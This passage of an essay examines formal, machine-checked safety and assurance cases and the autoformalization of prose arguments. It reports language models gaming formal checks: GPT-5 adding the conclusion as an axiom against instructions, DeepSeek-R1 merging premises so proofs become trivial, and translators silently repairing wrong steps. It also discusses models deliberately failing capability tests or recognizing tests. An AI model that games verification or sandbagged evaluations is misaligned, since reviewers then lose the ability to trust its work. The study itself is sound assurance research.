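    (complete : ∀ h, Found h)
    (managed : ∀ h, Found h → Managed h) :
    ∀ h, Managed h :=
  fun h => managed h (complete h)
```

Without `complete`, a model finder returns a countermodel with a single hazard that the engineers neither found nor manage.

Graydon says that the change would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends changes of this kind because deductive steps ensure that "doubts have nowhere to hide". Both agree that the change moves the doubt into `complete`, but they disagree about whether that is worth doing.

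It helps in one way, because a reviewer who sees `complete` can ask who searched, by what method, and whether a second team found anything the first had missed. The inductive version covers all this with the word "adequately", which is easy to overlook.

The premise `complete` is stronger than what the engineers believe. Even after a careful search, most would bet that they had missed a hazard. If they missed even a trivial one, `complete` is false and the proof no longer supports its conclusion, while the inductive argument is about as good as before.

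An author can avoid this by weakening the premise and the conclusion together. Suppose the listed hazards cause an accident with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per year, and unlisted hazards add at most another 1 in 100,000. Then the total is at most 2 in 100,000. This argument is deductive, and an engineer could believe both premises. It is also clearer than the original because it quantifies the risk. But if the author insists on the conclusion "they manage every hazard", the deductive version is worse, since reviewers have to approve a premise that is probably false.

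### Would a proof checker have caught real mistakes?

Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalize safety or security arguments. He kept 72 papers after reading titles and abstracts, and 20 after reading the full texts. Eleven of the 20 suggested putting some or all of an argument's content into symbolic, deductive logic. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Graydon selected the papers alone, and when a query returned a very long list (one returned 40,283 results), he looked at only the first sixty, so he may have missed some papers.

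Only one of the 20 tried to show that the mistakes a machine could catch are common. It cited the review of three safety cases by Greenwell and colleagues. Graydon went back to their counts of fallacies and asked what a proof checker could do about each kind:

| Fallacy | Times found | Why a proof checker may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author can state the bad step as a rule. |
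| Ambiguous language | 10 | The English that defines a symbol can be ambiguous. |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The checker does not know which evidence is key. |
| Red herring | 5 | The author can add a rule that makes an irrelevant premise count. |
| Hasty generalization | 4 | The checker does not know whether a set is complete. |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The author can state the bad step as a rule. |
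| Assuming that a whole is like its parts | 2 | The checker does not know how the parts interact. |

A *formal fallacy* is one that remains visible when we replace all the names in an argument with meaningless symbols. One example is inferring A from B and "if A then B". An *informal fallacy* depends on what the words mean. Graydon judges that none of these seven kinds is strictly formal.

His own example of an informal fallacy is a short program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. With the names changed, it looks like this:

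```
kind(desertBank, bank).
next_to(bank, river).
next_to(Thing, Place) :- kind(Thing, K), next_to(K, Place).
```

If a Prolog program states that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that whatever a kind of thing is next to, each member of that kind is next to as well, Prolog will prove that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river. Using separate symbols for the two meanings of "bank" would make the proof fail, but Prolog can't detect that two are needed.

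The table makes formal checking look less useful than it may be. Take the inference "reviewers read the code and it passed its unit tests, so the program meets its deadlines". Lean would reject this as it stands. It becomes acceptable to Lean only after the author adds a premise:

```
code_reviewed ∧ unit_tests_passed → meets_deadlines
```

Lean accepts this premise but can list it among the axioms for people to review, where the flaw is visible. Classifying the mistake as informal doesn't tell us whether reviewers would notice it more often in that list than in a page of prose. That depends on the reviewers, and Graydon points out that nobody had measured how often they miss formal fallacies either.

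### Who has to read it

A safety case also has to inform people. Managers consult it before changing how a plant operates, and engineers before modifying the design. Software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not. Graydon argues that formalization could make systems less safe if the notation leads these readers to make more dangerous mistakes than the prover catches.

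One group in his survey, Haley and colleagues, wrote a short formal proof that a system met a security requirement and supported its premises with informal arguments. One premise was that anyone with valid human resources credentials works in that department. The informal argument was that administrators are honest and reliable, and hand out the credentials in person, only to members of the department. Some of the group's industrial partners saw no use for the formal proof and wanted to go straight to the informal arguments, where the interesting doubts were.

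In the 2010 paper with the PVS encoding, Rushby also defended formalization as a way to divide the work between machines and experts. Much of a safety case consists of simple steps, and if a machine checks those, experts can save their review, which he called a "precious resource", for the parts that need judgement.

Graydon doubts that reviewers can separate the two jobs so neatly. For example, a case might give a task's running time as a premise, measured on the assumption that nothing interrupts the task. The premise looks wrong because other tasks do interrupt it, but it may be harmless if a later step adds the time for interruptions. The expert has to follow how the argument uses the premise, so the machine saves less of the expert's time than Rushby's division suggests.

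They agree on what is missing. Rushby wrote that the benefit depends on how often real safety cases contain unsound reasoning, and asked for experiments. Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey to admit that the benefit was still a hypothesis, and proposed five things to measure:

- how long reviewers take when they look only for informal fallacies, compared with both kinds, and how many formal ones they miss;
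- how long it takes to formalize an argument;
- how fast and how well people from different professions read the formal version, compared with an informal one;
- how many errors authors make when they fill in a standard argument pattern, with and without a tool that checks their entries;
- how long assessors take to judge whether evidence is sufficient, and how far they agree.

The first would test Rushby's claim most directly. The evidence for the later tools is of a different kind. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases in aviation and the nuclear industry. This feedback suggests that engineers may like the tool but, like ForeMoSt's case studies, it doesn't show how many mistakes the tool would prevent.

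### Deduction plus organized doubt

Assurance 2.0, the method that the outside reviewers used on Google DeepMind's case, is meant to address some of these objections without giving up deduction. Under this method, reasoning should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Where an author can't find a deductive step, they must acknowledge the gap in the case and give it special attention.

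In one example, three subclaims support the claim that a test process is sound: the method for judging test results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software people will use. To make the step deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby add a *side claim* that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests. This claim serves the same purpose as `complete` and needs its own evidence, much like a hazard analysis. Early in a project, an author can fill the gap with a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", which works like Lean's `sorry`.

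Evidence gets separate treatment. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well it *discriminates* between a claim c and its negation. If e is the evidence, P(e | c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure they discuss, from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is:

```
P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)
--------------------
P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)
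```

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Let c be "the model lacks a dangerous capability" and e "the model fails the tests", and suppose that a model without the capability fails 95% of the time. The weight then depends on what a *capable* model would do:

| A capable model | P(e \| c) | P(e \| ¬c) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
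| tries its best, and rarely fails | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| usually fails on purpose | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Both rows have the same test results. The figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers, but the question about the capable model is still worth asking.

The method also requires authors to search actively for defeaters. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, such as the possibility that the model failed the tests on purpose. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a user getting the model to do what it had failed to do in the tests. Authors should record each defeater and how they answered it, and can also write a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. These steps are meant to counteract confirmation bias, which is a risk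 when developers build a case for their own system.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the top claim justified when the safety case's authors have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The second condition raises Graydon's problem again because, as with hazards, answering every defeater found supports only inductively the claim that there are no other serious ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubt always remains and ask that people know about it and decide about it consciously. This is sensible advice, but people can follow it only for doubts they know about.

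### Rules with exceptions

Defeaters don't fit easily into ordinary logic, where an extra premise never removes a conclusion. If one premise is "a clean record means no accidents" and we later learn that someone with a clean record had an accident, our premises contradict each other. People instead take the clean record as good enough until they hear about the accident, and then change their minds.

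Logicians call reasoning in which new information can cancel a conclusion *non-monotonic*. Murugesan and colleagues use a program for it called s(CASP). Their introductory example is an assurance case written to convince a father that Tim, a college student, can safely drive his teenage son to a football game. A much simplified version looks like this:

```
safe_driver(X)   :- licensed(X), no_accidents(X).
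no_accidents(X)  :- clean_record(X), not reported_accident(X).

licensed(tim).
clean_record(tim).
```

Here `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and `not` means that the program *cannot prove* what follows. When the father queries `safe_driver(tim)`, s(CASP) works backwards from the claim. Tim has a licence and a clean record, and nothing in the file implies that anyone reported an accident, so the answer is yes.

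In the example, one of Tim's testimonials mentions a minor incident that the licensing authority never recorded. If we add this as a fact,

```
reported_accident(tim).
```

the same query fails, although all the earlier lines are still there. The father can then ask the opposite question, `not safe_driver(tim)`. This succeeds, and s(CASP) prints an explanation that leads back to the reported accident. No contradiction arises, because the rule about clean records always allowed for the exception.

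The weak point is `not`, because if nobody reads the testimonials, the program has no accident on file and Tim counts as safe. Graydon gives a good example of when such reasoning is acceptable, in which a woman opens her garage, looks inside, sees no car and concludes that there isn't one. How far we can trust her conclusion depends on how well she looked. We could add the condition `testimonials_checked(X)` to the second rule, so that having no accident on file no longer counts in Tim's favour by itself.

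Murugesan and colleagues also tried the method on a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone. People writing a case describe each claim as a property of an object in an environment, and a tool turns the descriptions into rules. s(CASP) can then search the whole case for user-specified patterns. One pattern required every assessment of the drone to be complete, and s(CASP) reported that the security assessment lacked this property. Another forbade anything from having both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks". Rules like these give the predicates some of the meaning that `safe` lacked in Rushby's PVS encoding, but only as much as somebody thinks to write down.

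### Why confidence does not multiply

An alternative is to give each premise a probability and calculate the probability of the conclusion. If a deductive argument has ten premises and we are 95% confident in each, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a hundred premises at 99% each, it gives about 37%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the premises are independent, and in a safety case they rarely are. The same team may have produced the evidence for all ten with the same faulty instrument. The probability that all ten are true is 95% if they are all true or all false together, but only 50% if no two are ever false together. We can't work out where it lies in this range from the individual figures. Even the correct figure is only a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, which may be true when a premise is false.

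The calculation also depends on the form of the argument. Suppose we are 70% confident that a model lacks stealth and 70% confident that it lacks situational awareness. Google DeepMind's argument needs only one of these claims, while the version its reviewers recommended needs both:

| The argument needs | If independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| either claim ("or") | 91% | 70% to 100% |
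| both claims ("and") | 49% | 40% to 70% |

A model that deliberately failed both sets of tests would make both claims wrong at once, which pushes the "or" version down towards 70%.

Multiplication can also penalize careful authors. If an author splits a vague premise into three precise ones and gives each the same 95%, the result falls from 95% to 86%, though nothing about the system has changed.

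More elaborate schemes have problems too. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Michael Holloway, 2017) tested twelve of them by varying the examples their inventors had published, and found that every scheme could give implausible results.

Assurance 2.0 largely avoids calculating with probabilities. Reviewers accept a claim once its evidence passes some threshold, then use it as a premise. But a valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if all its premises are true. A hundred premises can each pass a 99% threshold and still leave the conclusion doubtful, so checking each premise separately is not enough for a long argument. Someone still has to review the whole case and consider which errors could occur together.

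### What people dispute in AI safety cases

Published criticism of AI safety cases gives some idea of how much of this matters in practice. Feakins and colleagues made several complaints in March 2026, and a proof assistant would help with only some of them.

AISI's template for arguments about cyberattacks bases the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Lean would require a premise linking the two, and most reviewers would find "if the model fails these tests, it poses no risk" too strong.

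Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on a model's release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They want a case to cover a model's training and its use after release as well. They dispute what evidence a case should contain, and a valid proof from test results would not settle that.

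They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Training a model towards the wrong goal is a known hazard, but some AI safety cases consider only harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves unclear whether a wrong goal counts as a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and a prover would accept either definition of a hazard. Their own illustrative case concludes that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" because two hazardous events, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, are controlled. Read as a complete argument, this needs the premise that nothing else could lead to catastrophic impact, as in Graydon's example.

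Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks. Their doubt is about proving how a network behaves. Checking whether a conclusion follows from stated claims about the network is much easier, and the difficulty doesn't depend on the network's size.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to a formal argument. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, and the seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", states the premise that Graydon's example left out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the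 review, but it did not do so or remove anything.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they disagreed with it about why. They attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. This doubt about detection is an undercutting defeater. If the report would have looked much the same with a more dangerous model, P(e | ¬c) is high and the evidence has little weight, however well structured the argument is.

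METR's objections in its other reviews are also mainly about evidence rather than logic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's finding about the model's capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic could accept the same rule about what follows from crossing the threshold and still disagree about whether the models had crossed it.

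Outsiders can't always examine the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If a company published a machine-checked proof but kept its premises secret, readers would learn only that the conclusion follows from those premises.

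The line between inference and evidence is partly a matter of bookkeeping, since a deductive format turns every doubtful inference into a doubtful premise. "Sixteen colleagues think the model can't do this, so it can't" is a bad inference in prose and a bad axiom in Lean. Still, people could dispute one step in Anthropic's argument even if they agreed on all the evidence. The third claim is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, and none is as strong:

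| Basis | Misalignment of this kind is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to go wrong | somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes that Anthropic used | somewhat unlikely |
| The assessment of the models' alignment | unlikely |

Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start even, that each "unlikely" piece of evidence divides them by four (which alone would give a probability of 20%), and that each "somewhat unlikely" piece halves them. If the four pieces are independent, the odds become ¼ × ½ × ½ × ¼, or 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. But they may share a weakness. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could make both earlier and current models look better than they are. If all four pieces depended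 entirely on the same mistaken assumption, together they would support the conclusion no more than one of them does, and the probability would still be around 20%. To derive "very unlikely", an author would need a premise about how independent the four pieces are.

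## How much meaning changes in translation

Before a prover can check any of these arguments, somebody has to translate the prose into formulas. The philosophers and engineers described so far did this by hand, and most of them explained their choices. Language models can now do it in minutes. This automated translation is called *autoformalization*, and it could make it practical to formalize even a long safety case. But a prover doesn't check whether the formulas mean what the author wrote.

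### Four kinds of error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into four classes. The examples below use the small safety case, in which every model that fails all the tests is safe to release and M fails them all.

| Class | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation: a formula gets a premise wrong | `∀ x, Fails x → Safe x` | `∀ x, Safe x → Fails x` |
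| Fabrication: a formula matches nothing in the text | (no formula) | `Safe m` |
| Omission: a premise, or a condition in it, is missing | `∀ x, Fails x → Safe x` | `∀ x, Safe x` |
| Contradiction: the formulas can't all be true | `Fails m` | `Fails m` and `¬Fails m` |

People make such errors too. Kim and colleagues took most of their mistranslation types from earlier studies of single-sentence translation, including one that analysed 604,000 wrong translations by students.

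Some errors make the proof fail. If the arrow is reversed, Lean can't derive `Safe m`, and the author will look for the reason. The dangerous errors are those that make the proof easier, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. For instance, if a premise is mistranslated as "every model is safe", the conclusion follows without any test results. Kim and colleagues call it *formalization gaming* when an error makes possible a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed. They define it by its outcome, regardless of any intent to cheat on the language model's part.

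Dropping a whole premise can't make a consistent argument easier to prove, but it can hide a contradiction. Kim and colleagues had a language model judge translations and told it to ignore missing premises that were irrelevant to the conclusion. That would be too lenient for a safety case. For example, the rule about unmonitored models looks irrelevant to an argument about test results, but leaving it out would have hidden the contradiction in the small safety case.

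### A proof from a premise nobody stated

Translated faithfully, "M failed all the tests, so it is safe to release" has no proof. This version has one:

```
axiom Model : Type
axiom M : Model
axiom Fails : Model → Prop
axiom Safe : Model → Prop

axiom report : Fails M     -- from the text
axiom extra : Safe M       -- new

theorem release : Safe M := extra
```

Lean treats `extra` as an axiom like any other. Its list of the axioms that `release` depends on includes `extra` but not `report`, which shows that the proof does not use the test results.

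A translator could make the same step harder to spot by using one symbol for two different phrases. If `Safe` stands both for "failed all the tests" and for "is safe to release", the premise and the conclusion become the same formula, and no axiom looks out of place.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on everyday logic

Both tricks appeared when Kim and colleagues tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 (the August version) and DeepSeek-R1. The test had 303 logic problems in everyday language, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given the premises, and to support an answer of true or false with a Lean proof. If the code didn't compile, the model received the error messages and could try again, for up to three attempts in total. Kim and colleagues ran the whole test three times.

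When the models wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one pass, 87–99% of their outputs compiled. When they chose their own answers, 94–98% of their "true" or "false" answers were correct. Kim and colleagues then tried to induce unfaithful translations by telling the models which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false" for every problem. In some runs they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation allows at most one of the two proofs.

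The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. In each test condition, each model completed both proofs for 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, but many of these problems were faulty. Seven had contradictory premises, for example that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. After Kim and colleagues excluded the faulty problems, at most four remained in any condition. They also had a judge model classify 124 wrong answers, and it attributed 29 of them to unfaithful translations. The share was 35% with the hint and 16% without it, though both percentages are based on few answers.

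An obvious safeguard is to separate the translator from the prover. In this version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this code back with instructions to fill in the proof and leave the axioms alone. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and the judge sorted the other 105:

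| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge that the premises don't contain | 17 |
| Something with no basis in the premises or in common sense | 13 |
| Something that contradicts the premises | 12 |
| Other, or faithful after all | 4 |

It tended to do this after an honest attempt failed. DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms in only two runs. Its errors came earlier, in the translation, where there is no locked version to compare against.

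In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last Summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals in the host city wins the most at the Games. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise and conclusion the same formula. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading would "make the theorem trivial".

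GPT-5's additions are easy to catch, because a program can compare the two versions of the code. In the medals problem, GPT-5 also answered "uncertain", even though its proof compiled. DeepSeek-R1 answered "true", which counts as correct, and the judge model missed the altered premise. The judge also missed that "a design by Max" had been translated as a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six errors that it had missed. Their finding of no systematic gaming in one-pass translation therefore applies only to the kinds of gaming that their methods could detect.

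### How much newer models have improved

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much compilation rates overstate the faithfulness of translations. They had language models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation passed if it compiled and two other language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This criterion agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases.

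| Translator | Compiles | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without tools | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search, a drafting model and compiler feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, without tools | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without tools | 96.0% | 83.3% |

(GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models.)

For GPT-5.2 with tools, almost 30% of the statements compiled but failed the faithfulness check, and human reviewers confirmed about four fifths of these failures as real errors. In one case, the textbook says that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

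Compiler feedback was the most useful tool, but also the main source of translations that compiled but were unfaithful. Averaged over the other tool settings, it raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed the faithfulness check. A model that keeps revising until the error messages stop may produce a translation that no longer means the same as the original sentence.

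The two newest models did far better than the table suggests. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their compiling translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classed only four of these as real errors. The rest were mostly mistakes by GPT-5.2 or flaws in the textbook statements. However, Opus was reviewing some of its own work, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, since they are public. Still, mistranslation of textbook mathematics seems to have gone from common to rare within about a year.

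As unfaithful translations become rarer, the remaining ones become harder to find. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of the rejections are real errors, so anyone checking them will mostly find false alarms.

### A correct proof of a wrong argument

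A good translation of the theorem doesn't guarantee a good translation of the argument for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, describe a simple case. The theorem, which is true, is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The prose proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being non-negative. The factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof that compiles but uses the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

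The Lean theorem here means the same thing as the prose theorem, but the Lean proof doesn't follow the author's reasoning. Lean's check doesn't detect this, because it accepts any valid proof of the stated theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean. In one lemma, the paper bounds *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the two versions prove different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but doesn't show whether every step in the paper is correct. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

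An auditor of a safety case needs to check the prose argument itself, because managers and regulators will read it and act on it. If a translator repairs a bad step without mentioning it, the prover certifies the repaired argument and the bad step stays in the document. Such a repair wouldn't matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because any valid proof would show that.

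This could easily happen with Google DeepMind's safety case. A helpful translator might use the same symbol for severe harm through scheming and severe harm of any kind. The argument would then be valid, so no countermodel would show that the original conclusion is broader than the premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also repaired arguments, but they published the failed first version and every change.

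Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FaithformBench*, where they call it *silent correction*. They had a language model slightly alter 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems so that each became wrong. They then gave both versions to eight translation systems and ran an automated prover on the results. If the translation of an altered step was provable, the system had corrected the error.

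All four systems trained specifically for translation often did this. In one example, x is a number with 3ˣ = 5, and Cornish and colleagues had changed the correct answer, 45, to 51. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion can be proved from that assumption, including the wrong answer. When translating the correct version of the step, it had made x a real number, which is right. Among the specialized systems, the one that translated correct steps best also corrected wrong ones most often, probably because its training rewarded provable output. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, corrected wrong steps much less often.

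Rushby asks whether reviewers would notice if someone made a sound safety case slightly unsound. The same question therefore applies to translators. An auditor can test a translator by deliberately breaking a step and checking whether the formal version breaks too. A translator that passes may still be unfaithful in other ways. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by translating every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong one as 0 = 1.

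### Translating back

A reader who doesn't know Lean can have the formulas translated back into English and compare the result with the original. This makes some omissions easy to spot, such as when "safe to release to registered users for one year" comes back as "safe to release".

Translating the formulas back into English works less well when the meaning is only in a symbol's name. A predicate called `SafeForRegisteredUsersForOneYear` translates back into the right English even though the prover has no definition of a user or a year. The second translation can also introduce new errors or hide errors in the first. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that translating back only moves the problem, since somebody still has to establish that the English matches the formulas.

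*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct. According to *claimcheck* (2026), most systems that use round trips report only how well the whole system performed. But one study used labels assigned by people to compare a round trip with another method of checking Lean statements. The round trip had an F1 score of 0.65, and the other method had 0.85. F1 combines the share of errors a check finds with the share of its alarms that are justified, and a perfect score is 1.

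### Comparing translations by what follows from them

A prover can do part of the comparison if there are two formal versions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated rules from two Texas legal codes into logic, back into English, and into logic again. They then used a solver to test whether the two formal versions were equivalent. When the versions weren't equivalent, they tried to identify which step had gone wrong. By a separate measure, rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. The test is informative, but passing it doesn't rule out a change in meaning.

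Two translations can agree because both contain the same mistake, and different language models tend to make similar mistakes. Translations can also appear to disagree when they mean the same thing. When Zhang and colleagues tried to prove 183 pairs of accepted translations equivalent, they succeeded for 113 and got no answer for the other 70. In a safety case, each translator also invents its own predicates. If one writes `Safe` and the other writes `RiskAcceptable`, a solver can't connect the two until somebody adds an axiom that they mean the same thing, but whether they do is part of what the comparison was supposed to find out.

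Disagreement between translations can still be useful. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the same model translated "someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" once with "there is" and once with "for all". A reviewer who sees both versions knows to check what "someone" means.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use a related test that needs only one translation. A language model lists sentences that should follow from the original and sentences from which the original should follow, and a prover checks whether the same entailments hold for the formula. This resembles the criteria of reliability and ambitiousness that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller applied to Lowe's argument. On mathematical statements with planted errors, the method caught 89.6% of the bad translations and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones, while a language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the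 bad ones. The method can't detect differences in convention that affect no proof, and it will probably work less well in a safety case, where little follows from predicates like `Safe`.

### Matching the argument step by step

None of these tests checks the reasoning between premises and conclusion. *ProofFlow* (2025) addresses this by turning each step of the prose proof into a separate lemma that can use only the premises the author used at that point. In an ordinary Lean proof, everything proved so far is available at each new step, so an automated search can bypass the author's reasoning. Separate lemmas would suit a GSN tree, where each strategy should work from its own subgoals.

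Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, go further and list five conditions that a faithful proof has to meet:

| Condition | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The segments of prose, in order, make up the whole proof. | a script |
| Each segment makes one assertion. | a person or a language model |
| The formulas for the assertion and its assumptions are faithful. | a person or a language model |
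| The formal steps come in the same order as the prose. | a script |
| Each result that the prose cites appears in the formal proof before the step that cites it. | a script |

The method revealed at least 52 gaps in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. For example, the English edition at one point cites a proposition about halving an angle where the proof needs the next one, about halving a line. A prover searching for any valid proof would have used the right proposition and missed the mistake. The method also refuted an AI-written proof, which had asserted that a certain angle was a right angle.

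This is close to what an auditor needs. A person must still judge whether each formula matches its sentence, but can now do so one short sentence at a time. Mao and colleagues consider complete faithfulness unattainable, because prose leaves out steps that a formal proof must contain. In an audit, the translator should mark every added step so that reviewers can decide whether it was a harmless detail or a missing argument. So far the method covers only Euclidean geometry, where a fixed set of axioms determines what each step may assume.

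Giving the translator instructions takes less effort. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids extra axioms and weakened claims, and tells the model to leave `sorry` where it can't find an honest proof: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." This is good advice, but models don't always follow such instructions. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 not to modify the axioms, and it modified them in more than a tenth of the runs.

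### How reliable are human reviewers?

Each of these remedies needs people to make the final comparison or to supply the labels that show whether it works, and people don't always agree. In Zhang and colleagues' random sample, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 76–91% of translations. The three reviewers scored the statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2. In another case, most of them accepted a translation that lacked the condition *a* ≤ *b*. A check in Lean confirmed that the statement was false without it.

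Reviewers who didn't write the formulas may also miss what they would have learned by writing them. *Thinking Machines* (2025) points out that formalizing by hand forces a person to ask what steps an argument has and which commitments it needs, and that automatic translation may bypass this. Much of what Fuenmayor and Benzmüller learned about Lowe's argument came from deciding what to do about each countermodel. A safety team that receives finished formulas from a language model could miss less by asking for the failed versions too.

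### Prose that is vague on purpose

Lawyers often leave words such as "reasonable" undefined so that a contract can cover unforeseen cases. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues studied what happens to such text under strict logic, using 400 examples from a dataset built on real confidentiality agreements. Earlier annotators had marked whether a clause implied, contradicted or left open another claim. Under a strict definition, 71 examples changed from "implied" to "left open".

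Under one clause, the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer would normally infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Strictly, this inference needs the extra premise that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim followed or needed one more assumption.

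Language models fill such gaps freely. When given a clause about returning materials on request, one model added several axioms that weren't in the clause, about permissions, return obligations and duties that outlast the contract. Wang and colleagues also asked five models to classify the examples from the formulas, and compared their answers with a solver's results on the same formulas. The models were more accurate than the solver (83% against 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), but their answers often contradicted what the formulas implied, so asking a model what a solver would find can't replace running the solver.

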